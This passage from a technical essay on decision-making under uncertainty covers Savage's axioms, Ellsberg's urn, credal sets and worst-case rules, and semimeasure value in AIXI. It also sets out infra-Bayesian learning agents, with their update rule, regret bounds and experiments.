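Both constructions assume that all the agents consult the same oracle, which partly coordinates them. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or if both keep right. Either pattern is consistent, so one oracle could predict that both keep left and another that both keep right. Drivers who share an oracle agree on the side before they meet, but drivers with different oracles might crash even though each predicted the other correctly according to their own oracle.

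No computer can run these agents exactly, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth. They leave open how quickly the benefits disappear when the agent's hypotheses include only an approximation of the truth. Some researchers would instead replace the agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions.

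## Whether one probability distribution is enough

Every agent so far has had exact prior weights, such as the 0.5 that the agent at the box gives to each setting of lever B. If nobody has told the agent how B got its setting, that figure may seem arbitrary. Decision theorists, following the economist Frank Knight, distinguish risk, where the probabilities are given, from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds to assign them. In 1954, Leonard Savage published the best-known argument that a rational agent should act on a single distribution even without such grounds.

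### Savage's axioms

Savage derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. At the box, a state could be a complete payment table. Each deterministic policy would then be an act, because the table and the policy together determine every payment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out six axioms. In plain words, they require that:

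1. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome makes no difference to which act the agent prefers.
3. The agent's preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which they occur.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
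6. If the agent prefers one act to another, one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing the outcome of either act there would not reverse the preference.

Savage proved that an agent that satisfies these axioms ranks acts by expected utility, using exactly one probability distribution over the states. We can infer the distribution from the agent's bets. For example, if it would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, it considers heads more probable. The ranking must also cover acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains.

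The second axiom formalizes part of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote his example of a businessman considering buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted, but Baccelli and Hartmann describe a widespread view that the second axiom is the most contentious requirement of rational choice under uncertainty.

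### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined an agent's probability for an event as the price at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. Suppose the agent would pay 0.6 for a ticket on lever B paying and 0.6 for a ticket on B not paying. If it buys both, it spends 1.2 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.2 whatever happens. An agent can rule out guaranteed losses of this kind only if its prices obey the laws of probability.

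The argument assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price. An agent that pays at most 0.3 for either ticket and sells for no less than 0.7 also avoids a guaranteed loss. Buying both tickets costs it 0.6 and returns 1, and selling both brings in 1.4 and costs 1. The argument therefore shows that an agent's prices must be consistent, but it doesn't show that a gap between buying and selling prices is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports the philosopher Jon Williamson's reply that a single price makes sense as a standard for belief in a way that separate buying and selling prices do not.

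### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg directly challenged the second axiom. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and each of four bets pays 1 if the marble is one of the colours that bet covers.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
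| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single distribution can produce both preferences. If r, b and y are the agent's probabilities for the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The two choices differ only on yellow, where bets I and II both lose and bets III and IV both win. Under Savage's second axiom, an outcome that both bets share should not affect the choice between them.

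One response is that people who choose this way are making an understandable mistake. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that these people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it. If the stranger could fill the urn after choosing which bet to offer, it would make sense to avoid both II and III, and an agent with a single distribution could reach the same choices. Applying the rule is a mistake when the contents of the urn are already settled.

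The pattern may also be less common than researchers usually recognize. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which people become indifferent between the bets with known and unknown chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their work among the experiments that suggest the pattern is rarer.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) denied that the choices were mistakes and described them as deliberate and orderly. He said that many reasonable people do not wish to conform to the axioms in such cases. These people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they don't expect it to happen.

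There is good reason to think yellow matters. The chance of winning on blue depends on the unknown proportion, but the chance of winning on blue or yellow doesn't, because any shortage of blue marbles is made up by extra yellow ones. Savage's axiom assumes that the agent can value each colour separately, so someone who cares about the missing information has no reason to accept it.

A defender of single distributions can reply that they already represent missing information, since the box agent's joint predictions differ between levers A and B. That difference affects the agent's choice only when it has later pulls in which to use what it learns. With only one pull, the agent is indifferent between the levers, while someone who chooses as Ellsberg describes would pay to have A. The dispute is about whether missing information should count against an option even when the agent will have no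 later chance to use what it learns.

### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that an agent uses in place of a single distribution. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. For Ellsberg's urn, the credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1/3 to red and a total of 2/3 to black and yellow.

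An act f now has a range of expected values. Its lower and upper expectations are the two ends of that range:

lower expectation of f = min over p in C of E_p[f]

upper expectation of f = max over p in C of E_p[f]

where C is the credal set. The worst-case rule, also called maxmin, is to choose the act with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectations of bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so an agent that follows the rule prefers I to II and IV to III. It needs the whole set for this calculation. From the ranges alone, 0 to 2/3 for blue and the same for yellow, it would work out a lower expectation of 0 for bet IV.

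Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, identify the axioms behind this rule. They keep the requirement that the agent can rank any two acts, but weaken the independence axiom, which takes the place of the sure-thing principle in their framework. Mixing two acts with a third must preserve the agent's preference between them only if the third act has the same outcome in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either one. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the agent maximizes its worst-case expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

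An uncertainty-averse agent can benefit from hedging. Suppose another urn contains 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. A bet on either colour may have no chance of winning, so its lower expectation is 0. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. An agent with a single distribution never benefits from randomizing between two equally good bets.

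Under the worst-case rule, the agent wouldn't pay anything to exchange bet I for bet III, even though III wins whenever I does and also wins on yellow, because both bets have a lower expectation of 1/3. Baccelli and Hartmann note that when one act does at least as well as another in every case, maxmin never ranks it lower but doesn't always rank it strictly higher.

### When learning widens the set

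The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its members. Sometimes this makes the agent less certain than before, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010. Someone takes a statement about which you know nothing and writes either it or its negation, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails markings and toss the coin. It lands with the statement facing up.

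If x is the probability that the statement is true, the probability of heads is now

½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x

Your credal set contains every x from 0 to 1, so your probability for heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the coin had landed with the negation facing up, the probability would have been 1 − x, which has the same range. The example of the covered coin and the light that compares it with a hidden switch has the same structure. An agent that considers both switch positions equally likely stays at 1/2, but an agent with no probabilities for the switch does not.

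White objects that if you know every possible observation will leave you with the range 0 to 1 for heads, you have no reason to start with 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that no single distribution in the set has this problem, since its present probability for heads is the average of its possible later ones. The two possible later sets also differ, even though they give the same range for heads. Similarly, a committee whose members disagree about the statement would agree about the coin at first and disagree after the toss, although none of them had reasoned badly.

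This defends the belief better than the decisions based on it. Suppose you can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 on heads. Before you look at the coin, the ticket is worth 0.5 to you and you would buy it. After you look, its worst-case value is 0 and you would refuse. If you foresee this, you would pay as much as 0.1 to avoid looking. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an ordinary Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider avoiding dilation by changing the update rule or by excluding the credal sets that lead to it.

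Complete ignorance can also prevent learning. Suppose the agent at the box allows every weight from 0 to 1 for B's 0.9 setting. However many wins it sees, some of its distributions started with so little weight on that setting that they still give it almost none, so the range stays at 0 to 1. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 instead, three wins narrow it to between 0.88 and almost 1. Peter Walley, one of the main developers of the theory, accepted that a prior of complete ignorance has little practical use and recommended priors that come close to it.

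### When the agent abandons its plan

An agent that maximizes its worst-case expectation may also reverse its plan. In a variation on Ellsberg's urn, someone draws a marble and says whether it is yellow. The agent wins 1 if it is yellow, and otherwise may bet on red or on blue. Beforehand, planning to bet on blue amounts to bet IV, which has a worst-case expectation of 2/3, while planning to bet on red amounts to bet III, which has one of 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

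Now it learns that the marble is not yellow. Each distribution in the set gives red a new probability of

(1/3) / (1/3 + b)

which is lowest, at 1/3, when b is 2/3. The new probability of blue is 0 when b is 0. The lower expectations are therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and the agent switches to red. It ends up carrying out the plan that it had considered only half as good.

If the agent learns that the marble is yellow, it is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue, and if it learns that the marble is not yellow, it prefers red. Yet before it learns either, it prefers the plan to bet on blue. Similarly, a businessman might be willing to buy a property whichever candidate wins an election, but refuse to buy it before the election. This inconsistency is the best argument for the sure-thing principle. A Bayes-optimal agent with consistent discounting never prefers a plan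 that it will later not want to carry out.

The agent could choose a complete policy at the start and follow it even if it later prefers something else. If it expects to switch instead, it would pay up to 1/3 beforehand for a way to commit itself. The infra-Bayesian approach changes the update rule so that the original policy remains best.

### Beliefs that leave a choice open

Philosophers who defend indeterminate beliefs often rely more on evidence than on Ellsberg's choices. Your evidence about whether the climate will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 hardly seems to favor a probability of 0.75 over one of 0.75001. Mark Kaplan argues that an exact probability in such a case is more precise than the evidence justifies, even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation. Adam Elga, who opposes indeterminate beliefs, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish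 and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to see what exact probability you should assign to the next object being toothpaste.

Giving equal probability to equal ranges doesn't pick out a single distribution, because the result depends on how you describe the quantity. Suppose you know only that an ice crystal spends between 1 and 2 hours in a cloud. If all times are equally likely, the probability that it spends less than 1.5 hours there is 1/2. But you could instead describe the crystal by its rate of fall, taken as the inverse of the time. The rate is between 1/2 and 1, and if all rates are equally likely, the same event has a probability of 2/3. The set of all distributions over the possible times avoids this conflict, because it is equivalent to the set of all distributions over the possible rates.

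An agent can also know the exact probability of each of two events and still know only a range for the probability that both happen. If each of two levers gives a reward with probability 0.5, and the agent never sees both results together, the probability that both would give a reward could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Choosing a single number would add an assumption that no observation supports.

The usual objection to representing beliefs as a set of distributions is that the agent often can't use them to decide what to do. If it prefers one act to another only when that act is better under every distribution in the set, many pairs of acts remain unranked. Defenders of indeterminate beliefs accept this, and distinguish being undecided from being indifferent. Adding a penny to the payoff of one of two bets settles the choice for someone who was indifferent between them, but someone who was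 undecided may remain so.

Elga argued that this freedom leads to bad decisions. He considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each bet is between −10 and 15, depending on the coin's bias, so the agent may refuse either. But accepting both gains 5 for certain, so refusing both seems irrational.

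Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets, then acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule does. The worst-case rule also gives the right answer if the agent knows that both bets are coming and evaluates whole policies, since accepting both is worth 5 and refusing both is worth 0. However, an agent that applies the rule to each bet separately refuses them both. The worst-case rule therefore answers the objection about undecided choices, but only by judging each option by its least favourable distribution, which the arguments for indeterminate beliefs do not require.

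### Probability that a hypothesis leaves unassigned

AIXI seems to be the clearest example of an agent with a single distribution. But some of its hypotheses are programs that stop printing percepts, so its mixture is a semimeasure, which leaves some probability unassigned. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare three ways to interpret the missing probability.

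Suppose a semimeasure ν assigns probability 0.5 to the next symbol being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1. The remaining 0.2 is the semimeasure loss. The agent's utility is 1 if the symbol is 0 and 3 if it is 1.

The first interpretation treats the loss as a chance of death, so the sequence ends here with probability 0.2. The agent then needs a utility for ending. If that utility is 0, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the probability of ending at any point equals the loss there.

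If the loss is instead a defect in the predictor, the agent can remove it by normalizing the other probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, which gives an expected utility of 1.75.

The third interpretation treats the loss as ignorance. A program that has stopped printing makes no further predictions, so the missing 0.2 might belong to either symbol. The compatible distributions form a credal set called the core of ν, which contains every probability distribution p over infinite sequences such that

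p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

In the example, the probability of 0 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. The worst case assigns the full 0.2 difference to 0, the less valuable symbol, which gives an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

The agent can calculate this worst case without searching the core. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, extends the expectation to functions such as ν whose values don't add up. For a utility function f that is never negative, it is

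∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

In the example, the utility is certain to be at least 1, and ν assigns a probability of 0.3 to its being 3 rather than 1. The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. For bounded utilities and semimeasures of this kind, the integral equals the worst-case expectation over the core.

### What the standard value function assumes

Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's standard value function, in its recursive Bellman form, equals the Choquet integral of the discounted return if the possible rewards form a finite set whose minimum is 0. The recursive form counts the rewards an agent receives before its percepts stop, as the death interpretation would. The Choquet integral assumes the worst continuation of a history that has stopped, which is zero reward forever and so adds nothing to the return. The two values are therefore the same, and using the standard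 value function does not require the death interpretation.

The two interpretations give different results when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). These weights add up to 1, so the safe policy of always taking action 1 has a value of 1.

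An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). On the death interpretation, this risky policy is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance interpretation, the future after the percepts stop must still contain rewards of 1 or 2, and the worst is 1 forever. This adds another 2/3, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent takes the risk. Normalizing removes the danger from the model completely and makes the risky policy worth 2.

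The table shows what happens to these values when the rewards are negative.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Safe policy | Risky: death | Risky: worst case | Risky: normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 | −1 |
| −1 and −2 | −1 | −2/3 | −2 | −2 |

In the second row, every reward is 3 lower. This lowers the safe value, the worst-case value and the normalized value by 3 each, so an agent that uses the worst-case or normalized interpretation makes the same choice as before. An agent that uses the death interpretation now takes the risk, because an early end spares it further negative rewards.

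In the last row, action 2 is dangerous and also has the lower reward. Under the death interpretation, the agent still chooses it, because the chance of ending its losses is worth more than the extra loss on each step. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter had described such suicidal behaviour in 2016. A designer who accepts the death interpretation can't set the zero point of the reward scale arbitrarily, because it determines which lives the agent treats as worse than death.

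### What can be computed, and what remains open

The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and an algorithm can approximate both it and the semimeasure from below, then an algorithm can also approximate from below the Choquet value and the best value that any policy can achieve. Continuity here means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility.

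Intuitively, anything a program prints later can only raise the estimate of the worst-case value, because until then the estimate uses the worst possible continuation. On the death interpretation, the agent also needs the probability that a history ends at a given point. This probability is the difference between two quantities whose approximations both rise, so the estimate can rise or fall. For instance, if all possible rewards are zero or negative, and zero is one of them, an algorithm can approximate the standard value from above but usually not from below.

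Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that their new result makes AIXI easier to run. It doesn't directly improve on the known algorithms for near-optimal versions of AIXI, which already converge in the limit.

They know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match an agent's chance of dying. A program may stop printing when nothing dangerous is happening, and a robot whose cameras have been destroyed might still expect an endless series of black images. But they also say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a better-founded normalization may exist. Rescaling let the joint mixture of actions and percepts learn deterministic environments, which gives some support to treating the loss as a defect.

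A semimeasure also expresses a much narrower kind of ignorance than Knightian uncertainty in general. AIXI would still give each possible proportion of blue and yellow marbles in Ellsberg's urn an exact weight that depends on program length. It would leave unassigned only the probability of the programs that stop printing.

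## Agents that learn with sets of distributions

A credal set can represent an agent's ignorance about Ellsberg's urn, but updating the set in the usual way can make the agent abandon its plan. An agent in an unknown environment updates after every percept, so it needs a better rule. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, combines sets of distributions with a new update rule and a theory of learning.

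Infra-Bayesianism is mainly meant to avoid realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says that reinforcement-learning theory had paid little attention to agents for which this assumption fails. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Kosoy propose assuming only that the environment has some simple properties that an agent can learn and exploit, because the real world is too complex for an agent to describe exactly.

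### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Suppose an environment produces an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. An ordinary hypothesis must assign probabilities to all the bits, so it will almost certainly be wrong about the odd-numbered ones. A partial hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that make every even-numbered bit 0. This set contains the true distribution no matter what process produces the odd-numbered bits.

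Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. Under the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0, it can guarantee itself an average reward of at least 1/2 per bit by guessing 0 on those bits, even if it knows nothing about the rest of the sequence.

When the agent's actions affect its percepts, a partial hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions over percepts for each action. At the box with two levers, one partial hypothesis is that lever B pays with a probability of at least 0.6 on every pull. The probability may drift, or depend on what the agent did earlier, as long as it never falls below 0.6. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If this one is true, then B also pays with a probability of at least 0.3 on every pull, but the agent gains more from learning the stronger hypothesis.

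### Scaled distributions with an offset

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a finite version of the theory. Its basic object is the affine measure, or a-measure, a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. If f gives the return for each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

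a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b

A set Ψ of a-measures is an infradistribution (the general theory adds some technical conditions), and its lower expectation is the smallest of these values:

lower expectation of f = min over a in Ψ of a(f)

The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Before the agent observes anything, every scale can be 1 and every offset 0, which makes the set an ordinary credal set. If the set has only one member, the lower expectation is an ordinary expected value.

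An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways, by weighted mixture or by union. A weighted mixture is the set of all averages formed by taking one a-measure from each hypothesis and weighting it by that hypothesis's prior. Its worst-case value is therefore the weighted average of the hypotheses' worst-case values. A union puts all the a-measures into one set without weights, so its worst-case value is the lowest of the hypotheses' worst-case values.

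If the hypotheses are the two settings of lever B, mixing them with equal weights makes a pull of B worth 0.5, as it is for a Bayesian agent. Taking their union instead makes it worth 0.1, so the agent prefers lever A. A designer can also nest the two operations, for example by mixing several hypotheses that are themselves unions. For each thing the agent doesn't know, the designer has to decide whether to assign weights to the possibilities.

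### An update that keeps the plan

Suppose a credal set contains two distributions, and the agent observes an event that had probability 0.5 under the first and 0.01 under the second. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each separately, both remain in the set and neither counts for more than the other, even though the first gave the event fifty times as much probability.

The agent could instead keep the scales of 0.5 and 0.01. But if returns lie between 0 and 1, the second distribution cannot give a value above 0.01, so it would usually determine the worst case because it predicted badly. Most of its value was in histories that did not occur, and the offset records that value.

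The infra-Bayesian update has three steps:

1. Remove from each distribution the histories that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling the rest.
2. Add to the offset the return that the agent expected from the removed histories.
3. Shift and rescale the whole set so that a certain return of 0 has a lower expectation of 0, and a certain return of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

If L equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g is the return, Aryal and colleagues write the first two steps as

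(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The last step applies the same shift and the same factor to every member, so it cannot change which action is best.

In the variation on Ellsberg's urn, the agent wins 1 if the marble is yellow and otherwise bets on red or blue. Learning that the marble was not yellow made the agent switch its bet from blue to red. The table shows the new update applied to the two extreme members of the credal set.

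| | Urn without blue | Urn without yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of red, blue and yellow | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |
| What remains after "not yellow" | Red 1/3, blue 0 | Red 1/3, blue 2/3 |
| Offset | 2/3 | 0 |
| Value of betting on red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |
| Value of betting on blue | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |

The worst-case values are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. An urn without blue marbles no longer counts against betting on blue, because the agent would probably have won on yellow with that urn.

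Diffractor and Vanessa use an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, it is indifferent, because each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the agent would have said "tails" had the coin landed tails, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. With these offsets, saying "tails" after heads has a worst-case value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for saying "heads". Choosing "tails" agrees with the best plan that doesn't randomize, which is to answer "tails" however the coin lands.

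But suppose the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails. The offsets are then 0 and 0.25, so "heads" is worth 0.25 and "tails" is worth 0. The best answer depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

An ordinary posterior depends only on the prior and the evidence, but an infra-Bayesian update also requires the agent's reward function and its plans for histories that did not happen. Whether these extra requirements are justified depends on how much it matters that the agent carries out its original plan. The infra-Bayesian update rule reduces to Bayes' rule when every hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent assigns a weight to each one. Gilboa and Schmeidler described a corresponding rule in terms of preferences in 1993.

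### What the agent can learn

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how quickly an agent can learn partial hypotheses. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, receives an observation, and calculates a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns each action a closed convex set of distributions over observations. The model is true if the observation always comes from a distribution in the chosen action's set. This distribution may change from round to round and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

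The agent's regret against a model M is

T · (best worst-case reward under M) − (expected total reward)

in the least favourable environment that M allows. If M says that lever A pays with probability 0.5 and lever B with at least 0.6, the standard is 0.6 per pull. An agent that earns 0.6 has no regret against M, even if B really pays with probability 0.9. But the bounds apply to every true model in the class, so the agent's average reward must approach the highest amount that any of them guarantees.

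Appel and Kosoy chose this standard, which may seem undemanding, because comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight makes some problems intractable. For one family of environments, regret under that comparison would have to grow exponentially with episode length.

Their method has one part that estimates the environment and another that chooses actions. The estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor that, if the model is true, profits when the market's predictions keep departing from what the model allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can own more than that total, so the total error against any true model is limited. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit for a finite class of n models is ln(2n/δ). It grows with the logarithm of the number of models, as the limit for a Bayesian mixture does.

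This kind of accuracy does not prevent the market from overestimating rewards. Suppose that, under a true model, a lever's average reward is at least 0.7. If the actual average is 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction is compatible with the model but 0.1 too high on every pull. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. This limits the total overestimate to the order of √T.

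To choose actions, the agent considers how much reward it could lose under models that its observations would hardly distinguish from its current estimate. A quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures this loss, where a smaller ε admits only models closer to the estimate. If β is the limit on the estimator's total error and α the limit on its total overestimate, the regret is at most

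2T · dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ

Appel and Kosoy call a class of models learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, so that average regret per round tends to zero. A class is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, and it is not learnable if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every such power. The exact growth rate of regret remains uncertain. When dec(ε) is proportional to √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) (ignoring estimation error) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

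One of the theory's two applications is to robust linear bandits, where linear equations determine which distributions each model allows. The regret bound for these problems grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. It is proportional to the dimension of the class of models, while Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to the square of that dimension.

The other application is to robust MDPs, in which each action in each state has a set of possible results. With episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

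H · √(S³AT)

again up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the environment could always behave, within the model, so that the agent expects no more than 1 in further reward during the episode. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Under that bound, a tenfold reduction in the average loss takes a thousand times as many episodes, but under the new one it takes only a hundred times as many. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

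These theorems use ordinary credal sets without offsets and require a true model to hold in every round, whatever the agent has done before. If pulling lever B could end all reward, the hypothesis that lever A gives a reward with probability 0.5 in every round would be false. The theorems therefore weaken the realizability assumption but do not show how an agent can learn safely in an environment with traps.

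### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agents for reinforcement learning. The agents' update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so the program needs to store only the corners of each infradistribution. For a bandit, the program records how often the agent has pulled each lever and how often that lever produced a reward. At each step, it compares a finite list of policies and picks the one with the highest lower expectation.

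In the first test, an agent used a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and weights as a Bayesian agent. The two agents' results were identical on four ordinary two-lever bandits. The theory predicts this, so the test mainly shows that the program is correct.

Another test used two levers whose chances of giving a reward could change before every pull, for reasons unknown to the agent. The first lever's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's was always between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, it got 0.3 less per pull than the better lever would have given, while an agent that always pulled the first could get 0.5 less.

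Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second lever. The experiment therefore shows only that a Bayesian agent can do badly with an unsuitable prior. The infra-Bayesian agent would have kept pulling the second lever no matter how often the first one paid, because its hypothesis allowed an adversary to change the chances at any time.

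### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one. In the version Aryal and colleagues used, the open box contains 1. The closed box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, the average value is 10α for taking only the closed box and 11 − 10α for taking both, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at each accuracy they tested.

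The agent had nothing to learn, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and its model let the prediction depend on the policy. The experiment therefore tests the agent's decision rule rather than its ability to discover that someone is predicting it.

Diffractor and Vanessa represent a perfect predictor with ordinary environments, in which the closed box's contents are fixed in advance. In one environment the prediction is that the agent will take one box, and in the other that it will take both. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Taking one box is then worth 10 in the first environment and infinity in the second, so its worst case is 10. Taking both is worth infinity in the first and 1 in the second, so its worst case is 1. Without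 Nirvana, the worst case would be 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

One can object that the infinite reward excludes wrong predictions by assumption, which builds the desired answer into the problem. Appel later wrote that the trick now followed naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. Even so, the agent gets the right answer only if one of its hypotheses includes the predictor.

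### The cost of preparing for a trap

In the last experiment, one lever gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the lever that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever gave rewards more often, but none for whether its world was risky. The table gives the median regret and the proportion of runs with a catastrophe. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward.

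| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than the one with a very wrong prior. Thompson sampling lowered the latter's median regret only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which lever gave rewards more often and then avoided it, so its regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world would give a regret of 39.6.

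The reported losses imply that each pull of the trapped lever had a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 10. A Bayesian agent would then avoid the higher-reward lever if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%, so an even prior would have made it cautious. The advantage in the table is over an agent that was confident and wrong.

None of these problems has a state that the agent's actions can change, and all have few outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues report that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to time. They leave decisions over several steps, where the offset matters most, to future work.

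### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Almost any plan can end in disaster. A meteor could destroy the box whichever lever the agent pulls, so an agent that considered only the worst possible outcome would have no reason to prefer one lever to the other. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent has a prior over partial hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each of them.

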